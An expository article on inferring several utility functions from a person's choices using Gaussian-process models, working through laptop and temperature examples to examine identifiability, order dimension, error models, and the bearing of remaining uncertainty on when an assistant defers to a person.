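# Learning several utility functions from a person's choices, and what the remaining uncertainty means for deference

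## What does it mean to have several utility functions?

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what a person values from her choices. Most of its methods assume that each option has a single number for how much she likes it, and that she takes the option with the highest number. People do not always choose this way. Someone buying a laptop may care about both speed and lightness. If one laptop is faster and another is lighter, she may be unable to say which is better, but she can easily reject a third that is slower and heavier than both. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) uses a laptop example like this one to motivate a model in which a person has several utility functions, all hidden from the learner.

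### From one number to a vector

A utility function u assigns a number to each option, and it represents a person's preferences when she prefers x to y exactly if u(x) > u(y). Only the order of the numbers matters, so cubing them all or adding ten to each gives another function that represents the same preferences.

A utility function cannot represent every pattern of preferences. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences meet two conditions. Asymmetry means that a person who prefers x to y does not also prefer y to x. Negative transitivity means that if she prefers x to y, then for any third option z she prefers x to z, or z to y, or both. Few people would dispute asymmetry. Negative transitivity is more demanding because any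 third option must fit on the same scale as x and y.

Take four laptops, each with a score for speed and a score for lightness:

a = (4, 1), b = (3, 3), c = (1, 4), d = (2, 2).

Each pair of scores is a value of the utility vector u = (u1, u2), whose components are u1 and u2. With d standards there would be d components. One option dominates another when it is better on every component, and two options are incomparable when each is better than the other on some component. We assume there are no ties on any component, because ties complicate the definitions without adding much. The four laptops make six pairs. Laptop b dominates laptop d, because b scores 3 on both components and d scores 2. The other five pairs are incomparable.

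Suppose the buyer prefers one laptop to another only when it dominates the other. Then no single utility function can represent her preferences, because they violate negative transitivity. She prefers b to d, so negative transitivity requires that she prefer b to a or a to d, but she does neither.

A learner could still combine the scores into one by averaging them, but the average would rank laptops that she has left unranked. With equal weights, laptops a, b, c and d score 2.5, 3, 2.5 and 2, so b comes first. With a weight of 0.8 on speed, they score 3.4, 3, 1.6 and 2, so a comes first and d moves ahead of c. The only ranking in either list that she would endorse is b above d, which holds for any positive weights.

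### Two rules for choosing from a set

She cannot always name a single best option, so a description of her choices must allow for several. A choice function takes an offered set A and returns C(A), the options she does not reject. C(A) may hold one option or many, but it is usually assumed to be non-empty. The function does not record which of the options she kept made her reject the others. This is part of its appeal for collecting data, because she has less to report.

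A utility vector determines a choice function only when combined with a rule for choosing. Under the Pareto rule, the person keeps every option that no other offered option dominates. Under the best-on-some-component rule, she keeps only the offered options that rank highest on at least one component. The table applies both rules to the laptops.

| Offered set | Kept under the Pareto rule | Kept under the best-on-some-component rule |
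|---|---|---|
| {b, d} | {b} | {b} |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| {a, c, d} | {a, c, d} | {a, c} |
| {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, c} |
| {a, b, c, d} | {a, b, c} | {a, c} |

The two rules differ on compromises. Laptop b is second on both speed and lightness. It is acceptable under the Pareto rule because no other laptop dominates it, but not under the other rule, because it is never the best. The Pareto rule describes a buyer who would be content with a good all-round machine, while the other rule describes one who wants only the fastest or the lightest. Laptop d is a worse compromise than b, but it becomes acceptable under the Pareto rule as soon as the shop runs out of b.

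The two rules always agree on pairs. When only x and y are on offer, x is best on some component exactly when y does not dominate it, because y dominates x only if it beats x on every component. A learner who sees only choices from pairs therefore cannot tell which rule the person follows, and has to assume one or offer larger sets.

Benavoli and Azzimonti interpret a rejection as evidence that the person prefers some other offered option to the one she rejects. This fits the Pareto rule but does not quite fit the best-on-some-component rule, under which the buyer rejects b from {a, b, c} even though she would keep b if the only other option were a, or if it were c.

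### Three reasons for keeping both options

A person may keep both options of a pair for different reasons. She may be indifferent, meaning that the two have equal utility on a single scale. She may have a single scale on which they differ by too little for her to notice. Or she may notice the difference but have conflicting utilities, with one favoring the first option and another favoring the second.

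Economists have traditionally taken the answer as indifference. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) describes an experiment based on that reading. The 138 subjects saw 50 menus, each with two to four of six bundles of gift cards, and could tick as many bundles as they liked. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random and paid out on it. A subject who had ticked only some of its bundles could take any one of those and keep her full cash payment, or take an unticked one and lose part of the cash. If she had ticked them all, a lottery determined which one she got. So for someone who maximises one utility function, ticking everything is risky unless she is indifferent among the bundles.

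When a menu had two bundles, the subjects ticked both about 16% of the time. For 100 of the 138 subjects, Gerasimou could explain the choices with a single utility function if he set aside at most 15 of the subject's 50 choices. In the preferences he recovered, 83% of those 100 subjects were indifferent between at least two bundles.

So people fairly often keep more than one option when they are allowed to, but it is less clear whether they are indifferent when they do. The payment scheme identifies indifference only if we assume that the subject has a single utility function. A subject torn between books and coffee might also tick both and let the lottery decide. Response times do not settle the question either. Subjects took 7.6 seconds on average when they ticked both of two bundles and 5.8 when they ticked one. The extra time could mean that the decision was harder, but Gerasimou points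 out that it could also be the time needed for a second click.

The inability to notice small differences has a separate model, which goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1956. The person has one utility and a threshold. She picks the better option when the gap in utility exceeds the threshold and keeps both otherwise. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that only conflict between several utilities is, in their terms, a proper instance of incomparability. A threshold is a limit on what the person can notice, and a closer look at the options might remove it. With laptops a and c, though, a closer look would only confirm that one is faster and the other lighter.

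An observer can tell the reasons apart to some extent using choices alone. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can separate an indifferent person from an undecided one, once the theorist relaxes the standard consistency condition on choice. In the laptop example, the buyer keeps both of {a, b} and both of {a, d}. If she were indifferent each time, b and d would each be exactly as good as a, hence as good as each other, and she would keep both of {b, d} too. In fact she takes b and leaves d, so indifference cannot explain all three choices.

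A single utility with a threshold can still explain these choices. Give d a utility of 0, a and c a utility of 0.6 and b a utility of 1.2, and suppose she notices only gaps larger than 1. Then b against d is the only pair she can decide, exactly as with two utilities. Ruling out this explanation takes a fifth laptop, such as e = (4.5, 1.5), which dominates a and is incomparable with b, c and d. With a single utility and a threshold t, choosing b over d and e over a means that u(b) − u(d) and u(e) − u(a) each exceed t, so their sum exceeds 2t. But she also keeps both of {a, b} and both of {d, e}, so u(b) − u(a) and u(e) − u(d) are each at most t, and their sum is at most 2t. This is a contradiction, because both sums equal u(b) + u(e) − u(a) − u(d). The argument assumes that she answers without error, which real people do not.

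Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga use several utilities to model two kinds of incomparability. A buyer may leave a pair of laptops undecided because she cares about two things, or because she does not yet know whether she will use the laptop for simulations or office work, and so does not know what she cares about. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but in the second the buyer could resolve her difficulty by finding out how she will use the laptop.

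### Why a vector is enough

A person who finds some options incomparable might have preferences that no list of utility functions would reproduce, so using such a list to represent them needs some justification. Economists have studied this question since the 1960s in work on completeness, the assumption that of any two options, a person finds one at least as good as the other. If preferences are complete and transitive, a single utility function can represent them, at least on a finite set of options (infinite sets also need some continuity). Later results describe how preferences can be represented without completeness.

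In the standard theory of expected utility, people rank lotteries by the average utility of the prizes. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart that drops the assumption that any two alternatives are comparable. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. One of his repairs was to assume that a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, which is already close to a utility vector.

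In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved that a set of utility functions represents incomplete preferences over lotteries if the preferences meet the other standard axioms and the set of prizes is a compact metric space (a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets). This set of utility functions is unique in a well-defined sense.

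Options that are not lotteries have less structure to work with. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, obtained a vector-valued utility for preferences that are "not too incomplete". Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found the requirements surprisingly weak, except when the set of utilities has to be finite. That exception could be a problem for anyone who hopes to estimate two or three utilities, but it matters less when there are finitely many options, because there are then only finitely many ways to rank them. If a person's preferences are transitive and asymmetric, the rankings that agree with all her preferences are enough to reproduce them, though this may require many utilities.

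All of this starts from preferences, but a learner sees choices. *Choice functions over a finite set* (Moulin, 1985) summarises existing theorems that connect the two. These theorems rely on three conditions. Under Chernoff's condition, if a person keeps an option from a set, she also keeps it from any subset that contains it. Under expansion, if she keeps an option from each of two sets, she also keeps it from their union. Under Aizerman's condition, if some rejected options are removed from a set, she does not start keeping others that she had rejected.

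Benavoli and Azzimonti state that a choice function follows the Pareto rule for some finite list of strict rankings if and only if it meets all three conditions, and that it follows the best-on-some-component rule if and only if it meets Chernoff's and Aizerman's. The second rule can therefore violate Expansion, as it does with laptop b. The buyer keeps b from {a, b} and from {b, c}, so Expansion requires her to keep it from {a, b, c}, which she does under the Pareto rule but not under the best-on-some-component rule.

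These theorems are useful in practice because they reduce a question about sets to one about functions. If a person's choices meet the conditions, some utility vector reproduces them, and learning such a vector is enough to learn how she chooses. The theorems do not guarantee that the vector is unique or that its components are speed and lightness.

### Errors, beliefs and Gaussian processes

So far the buyer has made no mistakes. The usual way to let her make some is to add a random error to each option's utility whenever she chooses. With a single utility u, she takes x over y when u(x) plus its error is larger than u(y) plus its own. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, which is the choice noise, the probability that she picks x is

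Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The √2 is there because the difference of two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 σ. (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga leave it out, so their σ is √2 times as large for the same behaviour.)

Consider speed alone, with σ = 1. Laptop b scores one point higher than d, and she picks b over d 76% of the time. Laptop a scores two points higher than d, and she picks a over d 92% of the time. With a gap of a tenth of a point, she picks the faster laptop 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

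With two utilities, noise can make a dominated option look incomparable. If she makes independent errors on speed and on lightness, b looks better than d on both only 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. In about 6% of cases d looks better on both, and in the remaining 36% each looks better on one, so she keeps both.

The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible utilities before it has seen any choices, and updates it to a posterior, which is the distribution after seeing them. For example, a learner might know that b and d differ by one point of speed but not which is faster, and give each possibility a prior probability of one half. If the buyer then picks b for speed, the posterior probability that b is faster is 0.76 with σ = 1. If she picks b again, it rises to 0.91, and if she then picks d, it falls back to 0.76. One slip lowers the learner's confidence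 but does not overturn its conclusion, as it would if the learner took every choice to be correct.

That example has only two possibilities. A real utility function has a value for every option the person might meet, including options she has never compared, so the learner needs a joint prior over all of those values. A Gaussian process is one such prior, a probability distribution over functions in which the values of any finite set of options are jointly normal. The modeller specifies a mean, usually zero, and a kernel, which is a formula for the covariance between the values of any two options. Typically, the kernel makes the values of similar options more highly correlated than those of dissimilar options.

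One example in Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial is the temperature at which a person likes to keep her home. Suppose the prior for the utility of each temperature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the utilities of two temperatures r degrees apart is exp(−r²/8). Then 20 and 21 degrees have a correlation of 0.88, while 20 and 25 have one of 0.04. Suppose the learner is told only that she prefers 20 degrees to 25, and assumes no error. The expected utility of 20 degrees rises from 0 to 0.55, and that of 25 falls from 0 to −0.55. The expected utility of 21 degrees also rises, to 0.43, even though nobody asked her about it, because 21 is close to 20.

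After comparisons like this one, the posterior is no longer exactly a Gaussian process. It is skewed, because the learner has found out only which of two values is larger. Much of the technical work is in approximating this posterior. For a utility vector, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga give each component an independent Gaussian process prior, and the observed choices then link the components.

The posterior also shows how uncertain the learner is at each point, and some of that uncertainty never goes away. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon plot the posterior for a single invented utility after 30 comparisons. Its mean differs from the invented utility, but both curves produce the same preferences, so the learner cannot tell them apart from error-free comparisons.

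### The assistance setting

Uncertainty about a person's utilities matters more when something is going to act on the estimate. In the assistance setting, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon adopt from earlier work on AI safety, an assistant's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences. It does not know these preferences at the start, and her behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In their example, a customer service employee at an online shop has to decide whether to refund a buyer who reports a faulty product. Suppose the status quo o is an immediate refund, and the assistant has found a new option x, which is to ask the buyer to send the product back for inspection first. The assistant has watched the employee choose in other cases and has formed a posterior over her utilities. It can now carry out x, leave o in place, or defer and let her decide between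 the two. Which of these serves her best depends on how unsure the assistant is about her utilities and on how often she makes mistakes.

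## How much do choices reveal about the separate utilities?

A learner becomes less uncertain about a person's utilities as it sees more of her choices, but some uncertainty remains however many it sees. To find out how much, suppose the laptop buyer never makes a mistake and the learner sees which laptops she keeps from every possible set. The learner then knows her whole choice function, so seeing more choices would add nothing. A feature of her utilities is identifiable if the learner can work it out from this function. How much is identifiable depends on the rule she follows and on which options exist.

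### Scale and labels

As with a single utility, only the order of the scores on each component matters. An increasing transformation, such as cubing, leaves the buyer's choices unchanged, and each component can have its own. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, allow any non-decreasing transformation. (Strictly, it has to be increasing, because a flat stretch would turn some preferences into ties.)

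This is a problem for anyone who adds the components. With the original scores, the sums are 5 for a, 6 for b, 5 for c and 4 for d, so b comes first. After cubing speed, they are 65 for a, 30 for b, 5 for c and 10 for d, so a comes first. Both sets of scores fit all her choices equally well, so an assistant that picks the laptop with the highest sum is relying on a scale that her choices do not determine.

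The labels are not identifiable either. Swapping u1 and u2 doesn't change the buyer's choices, and d components can be ordered in d! ways. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga point out that every reordering gives the observed choices the same probability, which complicates some methods for computing the posterior. However, a learner that swaps the labels for speed and lightness still predicts the same choices.

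### Different rankings, same answers

Pairwise choices among the four laptops do not determine the two rankings, even if we ignore which one is for speed and which is for lightness. The true rankings are a, b, d, c for speed and c, b, d, a for lightness, but the rankings a, c, b, d and b, d, c, a would produce the same choices. In each set, b is above d in both rankings and every other pair of laptops appears in opposite orders, so b dominates d and all other pairs are incomparable.

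No increasing transformation or relabelling turns one pair of rankings into the other. In the true pair, b lies between a and c on both components, so it is a compromise between them. In the other pair, c is the compromise between a and b. In a third possible pair, a is the compromise.

| Rankings | Compromise among a, b and c | Kept from {a, b, c, d} under the best-on-some-component rule |
|---|---|---|
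| a, b, d, c and c, b, d, a (true) | b | {a, c} |
| a, c, b, d and b, d, c, a | c | {a, b} |
| c, a, b, d and b, d, a, c | a | {b, c} |

These three are the only pairs of rankings that fit. With two components, the two rankings must put each incomparable pair of laptops in opposite orders, so one ranking is the reverse of the other except that b stays above d. This is possible only if b and d are next to each other. If a came between them, for example, the other ranking would have to put d above a, a above b and b above d, which is impossible. So b and d form a block, and the three pairs of rankings differ only in whether a, c or the block is in the middle.

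Under the Pareto rule, showing the buyer larger sets reveals nothing new, because her choices from pairs show which laptops dominate which, and that determines what she keeps from every set. Under each pair of rankings in the table, she keeps {a, b, c} from the full set. The best-on-some-component rule is different because, as Benavoli and colleagues note, pairwise comparisons do not define it. A buyer who follows this rule keeps {a, c} from all four laptops under the true rankings, and {a, b} or {b, c} under the alternatives. One choice from the full set, or just from {a, b, c}, therefore distinguishes the pairs of rankings.

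Interpreting her choices this way requires knowing which rule she follows. If she makes no errors, rejecting b from {a, b, c} even once rules out the Pareto rule, since she keeps b in both {a, b} and {b, c}. If she makes errors, the evidence builds up more slowly. Benavoli and Azzimonti give an example in which a person chooses twice, each time keeping two specialised options out of three. One of the two rejected options is a compromise that neither of the options kept dominates. With σ = 1 in their model, these two choices have a likelihood of about 0.71 under the best-on-some-component rule and 0.35 under the Pareto rule, so they favor the first rule by a factor of only about two.

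Some ambiguities remain under both rules. Suppose a shop sells two premium laptops, p = (8, 7) and q = (7, 8), and two budget laptops, r = (4, 3) and s = (3, 4). Both premium laptops dominate both budget ones. The speed ranking is p, q, r, s and the lightness ranking is q, p, s, r. But a different pair of rankings, p, q, s, r and q, p, r, s, would lead to the same choices from every set under either rule, because the buyer considers the budget laptops only when no premium one is available. Her choices show that she is torn between p and q and between r and s, but not whether she likes p and r for the same reason.

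For two components, *Hereditary classes of ordered sets of width at most two* (2021) gives two conditions that together hold exactly when the rankings are unique. If a line joins every two incomparable options, the options fall into connected groups, and the first condition is that at most one group has more than one member. The premium and budget laptops fail it because they form two groups of two. The second condition is that, within the larger group, any smaller subset whose members all have the same relation to each option outside it must be a chain, meaning that every two of its members are comparable. Laptops a, b, c and d fail this condition because b and d are each incomparable with both a and c, but a and c are also incomparable with each other.

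Adding the right laptops can remove the ambiguity. Let f = (2.5, 0.5) and g = (0.5, 2.5). Then a and b dominate f, while b and c dominate g, and every other pair that involves f or g is incomparable. These answers are enough to show that b is the compromise between a and c:

- Take the component on which a beats b. Since b dominates g, a also beats g on this component. But a and g are incomparable, so g beats a on the other component.
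- On that other component, c beats g, g beats a and a beats f, so c beats f. Since c and f are incomparable, f beats c on the component we started with.
- On the starting component, b beats f and f beats c, so the order is a, b, c.

Continuing in this way fixes both rankings of all six laptops, but not which label belongs to which ranking. The buyer's answers about pairs and the Pareto rule are enough to do this only because the shop has f and g.

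### What smoothness adds

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon fit their model to a person with two hidden utilities and find that it recovers them well. They remark that the learned utilities belong to a class "related by a monotonic increasing transformation" that leads to the same choices. Increasing transformations do preserve choices, but the laptops show that two utility vectors can lead to the same choices without being related in this way.

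Their model recovered the right utilities from 100 choices among 60 options. The three choices that they list are all from pairs. If all 100 were, the data cover less than 6% of the 1,770 possible pairs, and many rankings would fit. But the options are points on a line, and the Gaussian process prior favors utilities that change smoothly along it. Benavoli and Azzimonti report a similar success with 200 sets of three drawn from 60 cupcake recipes that differ only in the amount of butter. In both cases, the prior must have helped by ruling out many utilities that the choices alone would have allowed.

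A smoothness prior reveals more about the separate utilities when the options are close together. Suppose that a person finds any two of 20, 21 and 22 degrees incomparable, because a warmer home is more comfortable but costs more to heat. As with laptops a, b and c, her choices do not reveal which temperature is the compromise. Without a smoothness assumption, each would have a probability of one third. If two independent components each have the Gaussian process prior from the earlier temperature example, with correlation exp(−r²/8) between temperatures r degrees apart, the posterior probability that 21 degrees is the compromise is 94%. If the options are 16, 20 and 24 degrees, the same prior makes the utilities at different temperatures nearly independent, and the probability that 20 degrees is the compromise is only 39%.

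The learner's confidence in the first case comes from the prior, so it would be just as high if the prior were wrong about her. Asking her about the same three temperatures again would not change that confidence, because she would give the same answers.

Asking about more temperatures can replace some of this assumption with evidence. Suppose she finds every pair of temperatures between 16 and 24 degrees incomparable, and assume only that her utilities are continuous. A continuous function that never takes the same value twice must either always rise or always fall. One component therefore rises with temperature and the other falls, so the rankings are identifiable up to labels. With ten separate temperatures and no continuity assumption, more than 1.8 million pairs of rankings would fit the same answers.

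But continuity is not always enough, even with unlimited data. Suppose that the options are the numbers from −3 to 3 and the true components are u1(x) = x and u2(x) = sin x. Every positive option dominates 0, and 0 dominates every negative option. Swapping the two components for the negative options only does not change the person's choices under either rule, because labels do not matter within each half and a positive option always beats a negative one. One of the new components equals x for positive options and sin x for negative ones, so it matches neither of the old components. Both new components are still smooth at 0, because x and sin x have the same value, slope and curvature there. This is the premium and budget ambiguity with a continuous range of options.

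This can happen because a single number describes each option, so the options' utility vectors trace a curve. With two or more features, the vectors can fill a region of the plane. If a shop had a laptop for every combination of speed and lightness in some range, there would always be laptops like f and g to settle which option is the compromise, and the pairwise answers would determine both rankings, except for which label each one gets. So the remark about increasing transformations, with relabelling also allowed, is right for two components when the options are varied enough. When the options are few or lie along a line, whether the remark holds may depend on the prior.

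### The smallest number of utilities

Choices only partly identify the number of components. In order theory, a realizer is a set of rankings that together reproduce a dominance relation, and the relation's order dimension is the size of its smallest realizer. *Boxicity and Poset Dimension* (2010) credits the concept to Dushnik and Miller. An order dimension of one means all options are comparable. The dominance relation among laptops a, b, c and d has an order dimension of two.

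Some dominance relations need three rankings. Here are three good laptops, each with one weakness, and three poor ones, each with one relative strength.

| Laptop | Speed | Lightness | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| G2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| G3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| P1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| P2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each good laptop dominates the two poor ones with different numbers and is incomparable with the poor one that shares its number. For instance, G1 beats P1 on lightness and battery life but is slower. To reproduce this pattern, some ranking must put P1 above G1, some ranking must put P2 above G2, and some ranking must put P3 above G3. *Dimension of posets with planar cover graphs excluding two long incomparable chains* (2016) states that, in general, rankings that respect dominance form a realizer exactly when each incomparable pair appears in both orders.

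No single ranking can meet more than one of these requirements. A ranking that put P1 above G1 and P2 above G2, for example, would have to run P1, G1, P2, G2 and back to P1, because G1 dominates P2 and G2 dominates P1. The six laptops therefore need three rankings, and no pair of utilities, whatever their form, could explain the buyer's choices.

The incomparable pairs determine whether two rankings suffice. With two components, if x is faster but heavier than y, and y is faster but heavier than z, then x is faster but heavier than z, so the incomparable pairs form an ordering of their own. *4-Connected Triangulations on Few Lines* (2019) states the converse, that two rankings are enough whenever the incomparable pairs can be arranged into such an ordering. Testing whether three rankings suffice (whether the order dimension is at most three) is much harder. Yannakakis showed that this problem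 is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

The order dimension is a lower bound on how many utilities the person has. The laptop buyer might also care about price, and rank the four laptops c, a, b, d on it. Adding this ranking changes none of her pairwise answers because it puts b above d, and the same is true of the other eleven rankings that do so. Her choices can therefore prove that she has at least two utilities, but they can't rule out more.

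The exception is a person who never finds two options incomparable. Then all her components must rank the options identically, and the extra ones are copies. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga saw this when they fitted two utilities to 500 pairwise choices that they had generated from one. The two learned curves coincided, and they matched the true one up to a scaling factor. (Choosing the number of utilities from noisy data is a separate, statistical problem.)

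### Lotteries and mistakes

Choices between laptops reveal only the order of the scores, but choices between lotteries also reveal something about the distances between them. If the buyer can have either laptop b or a coin flip between a and c, the coin flip has an expected score of 2.5 on both speed and lightness, while b scores 3 on both. If she judges lotteries by their expected score on each component, she takes only b. Under either alternative in the table of rankings, b is below both a and c on one component. The coin flip would then have a higher expected score on that component, whatever the numbers are, and she would keep both b and the coin flip. So this one choice can rule out both alternatives.

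Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed what unlimited choices between lotteries determine. Two sets of utilities represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone, once we add all constant functions to each set. The cone consists of all the functions one can make by adding components together with non-negative weights, along with the limits of such functions. Giving the buyer a third component, the average of speed and lightness, changes nothing, because a lottery that is better on both speed and lightness is also better on their average. Adding a component that ranks the laptops a, c, b, d would not affect her choices between laptops, but it would affect her choices between lotteries, because she would no longer prefer b to the coin flip.

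For the buyer, the edges of the cone are speed and lightness, so her choices between lotteries identify each of them up to a positive multiple, an added constant and its label. If a component were a weighted sum of the others, it would not be on an edge, and the learner could not tell whether the buyer had it.

The same geometry applies when each component is a weighted sum of known features, such as processor speed and weight in kilograms. With a wide enough range of laptops, the learner finds out which changes in the features improve every component, which determines the cone of weights. Both results depend on strong assumptions. The first requires a person to treat each component as an expected utility, and the second requires utilities to be linear in the features.

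A person's mistakes also show how far apart options are in utility, provided she makes more of them when the options are close. If she always picks the better option, her choices don't show how much better it is. If there is only one utility and the errors are normal, her choice frequencies determine the ratio of each utility gap to the choice noise σ. The absolute scale remains unknown, so Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga fix the scale of the kernel and estimate σ.

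With two utilities, the learner can even use the buyer's errors to separate the rankings. Suppose the buyer makes independent normal errors on each component with σ = 1, and the learner shows her a and b many times. She keeps only a 6% of the time, only b 22% of the time and both the rest of the time. Let s be the probability that a looks faster and t the probability that a looks lighter. Then st = 0.06 and (1 − s)(1 − t) = 0.22, so one of them is 0.76 and the other is 0.08. So a is ahead by one point on one component and behind by two points on the other.

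The same method shows that a and c are three points apart on both components. This rules out the rankings in which c lies between a and b, since a and b would then be further apart than a and c. The method relies on knowing the shape of the errors, and a learner that assumed a different shape would infer different distances. It also needs a lot of data when one option is far better than another, because she rarely chooses the worse one.

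### Are the components in the person's mind?

The representation theorems show only that some utility vector reproduces a person's choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon describe her as having more than one utility in mind, but she may decide in a completely different way, and the components may be only a convenient description. The ambiguities above make this worry more concrete, because a learner with several equally good descriptions has no grounds for saying that one of them is what she has in mind.

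In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize preference-based models more broadly. They argue that a preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons for the ordering. Without those reasons, they think, a model is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. They also point out that utility functions are too flexible to identify without restrictions. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function that ranks apples above oranges would explain the purchases, but so would one that assigns a value of one to exactly that sequence.

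They themselves suggest vector-valued rewards as a way to represent options that a person cannot rank. In their own model, a person evaluates the options by several separate concepts, weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then decides. They mention a vector with one component for each kind of evaluation as one way to build this model. But they doubt that decisions alone carry enough information about concepts such as helpfulness or novelty, which involve more than a score on some observable feature. They suggest that a learner might take some of this information from language, since large language models seem to capture roughly how people use such words.

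One reply is that a learner does not need to know what is in the person's mind. Benavoli and Azzimonti take this view of their cupcake example, where the aim is only to predict which cupcakes someone will choose. The three pairs of rankings in the table predict her choices equally well, provided that she follows the Pareto rule and the shop only ever sells a, b, c and d.

The reply is weaker when a new option arrives. Suppose the shop gets a laptop m whose features and utilities are both halfway between those of a and c. With the true scores, m = (2.5, 2.5), and the buyer will reject it if b is on offer. If c were instead the compromise between a and b, m would beat b on one component and lose to it on the other, and she would keep both. So two models that fit every choice she has made so far can give different predictions about the next one, which is the kind of failure that Zhi-Xuan and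 colleagues warn about. An assistant that proposes new options will face this problem more often than one that chooses from a fixed list.

A defender of utility vectors could answer that this is a reason to collect better data, not to give up on utilities. The buyer's choice between m and b would itself show that one of the models is wrong. Extra options, lotteries and reasonable assumptions about smoothness all narrow the possibilities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favor adding assumptions, in their case about how people decide with limited time and attention. This answer seems right about prediction, but it does less to address the point about reasons, because even a learner that has recovered both rankings has to name them by comparing them with features it can observe. If one ranking matches processor speed for every laptop in the shop, the learner will call it speed, though the buyer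 may only want a laptop that looks expensive, and the fast laptops in this shop look expensive.

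## How does a learner infer a vector of utilities from choices?

With four laptops and a buyer who makes no mistakes, one can find by hand every pair of rankings that fits her choices. More options, or a buyer who makes mistakes, require a systematic method. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga use Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a Gaussian process prior for each component of the utility vector, multiplies the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the observed choices given a utility vector), and rescales the result to get the posterior. Most of what is specific to this problem is in the likelihood, which has to cover the case where she keeps several options.

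### One utility

Suppose first that the person has one utility function u and chooses from pairs. As in the first section, she picks x over y with probability

Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ) ),

which statisticians call the probit likelihood. If her errors are independent from one choice to the next, the likelihood of all her answers is the product of these probabilities. Take speed alone, with σ = 1. If the buyer picks b over d and then a over d, the true scores have a likelihood of 0.76 × 0.92 = 0.70. Scores that put d first have a much lower likelihood, so the posterior moves away from them.

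As σ approaches zero, each factor becomes 1 if u ranks the chosen option higher and 0 if it does not. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the functions that agree with every choice. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with someone choosing a home temperature between 10 and 25 degrees. After 19 error-free comparisons, none of which involves 18 degrees, the learner cannot tell whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, the learner is almost certain that she does, even though she has never been asked to compare those two temperatures.

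Their tutorial uses the same procedure for all its models:

1. Write down a likelihood, which specifies how utilities lead to choices.
2. Give every utility function a Gaussian process prior.
3. Approximate the posterior for the utilities of the options in the data.
4. Tune the kernel and σ so that the observed choices are as probable as possible.
5. Extend the posterior to new options and predict what the person will choose from them.

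Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon include the √2 in their paper of December 2025, while Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga leave it out. For choices from pairs, a learner that estimates σ from the data will make the same predictions either way, because the √2 only changes the units of σ. The difference matters if someone takes a value of σ from one paper and uses it in the other's formula. With σ = 1 and a gap of one point, the person picks the better option 76% of the time with the √2 and 84% of the time without it.

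The two formulas also correspond to different explanations of her errors. With the √2, each option's utility has its own random error. Without it, her errors come only from the difficulty of comparing options with similar utilities. For the laptop example, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga find the second explanation more natural, because the buyer can see a laptop's features exactly.

The explanations lead to different predictions when one option takes part in several comparisons. Suppose three laptops are equally good and the buyer picks one. If each laptop has its own error, each is equally likely to come out on top, so the probability of any particular choice is 1/3. If she makes a separate judgment about each pair, the chosen laptop has to win two comparisons, which happens with probability 1/4. (In the remaining quarter of cases her judgments form a cycle and no laptop wins both of its comparisons.)

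Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga state that separate comparisons never give a higher probability than errors attached to the options do. This is true if both calculations include the √2, but their formula for separate comparisons omits it. With σ = 1 and a single rejected option that is one point worse, that formula gives 0.84, while errors attached to the options give 0.76.

Assuming the wrong kind of error can distort the inferred utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 temperature comparisons in which each temperature had one fixed error, as drafts in a house might cause. A model that assumed a new error in every comparison fitted the errors as if they were preferences. It produced the wrong utility curve and underestimated the uncertainty.

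### Several utilities and two options

With d utilities, the learner needs a probability for each of three answers: she keeps only x, she keeps only y, or she keeps both. Let pᵢ be the probability that x looks better than y on component i, which is the probit formula with uᵢ in place of u. If her errors on different components are independent, then

- she keeps only x with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_d,
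- she keeps only y with probability (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_d),
- she keeps both with whatever probability remains.

Laptop e = (4.5, 1.5) from the first section dominates a = (4, 1) by half a point on each component. With σ = 1, each pᵢ is Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64. She keeps only e with probability 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 and only a with probability 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13, which leaves 0.46 for keeping both. So her most likely answer is to keep both, the same answer she would give if the laptops were incomparable. Without the √2, the probabilities would be 0.48 for only e, 0.10 for only a and 0.43 for both.

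A learner that assumes independent errors could mistake a buyer with several utilities for one with a single utility. This could happen if the buyer made the same error on speed as on lightness, perhaps because a laptop's color affects her whole impression of it. Then e would look better on both components 64% of the time and worse on both otherwise, so she would never keep both laptops.

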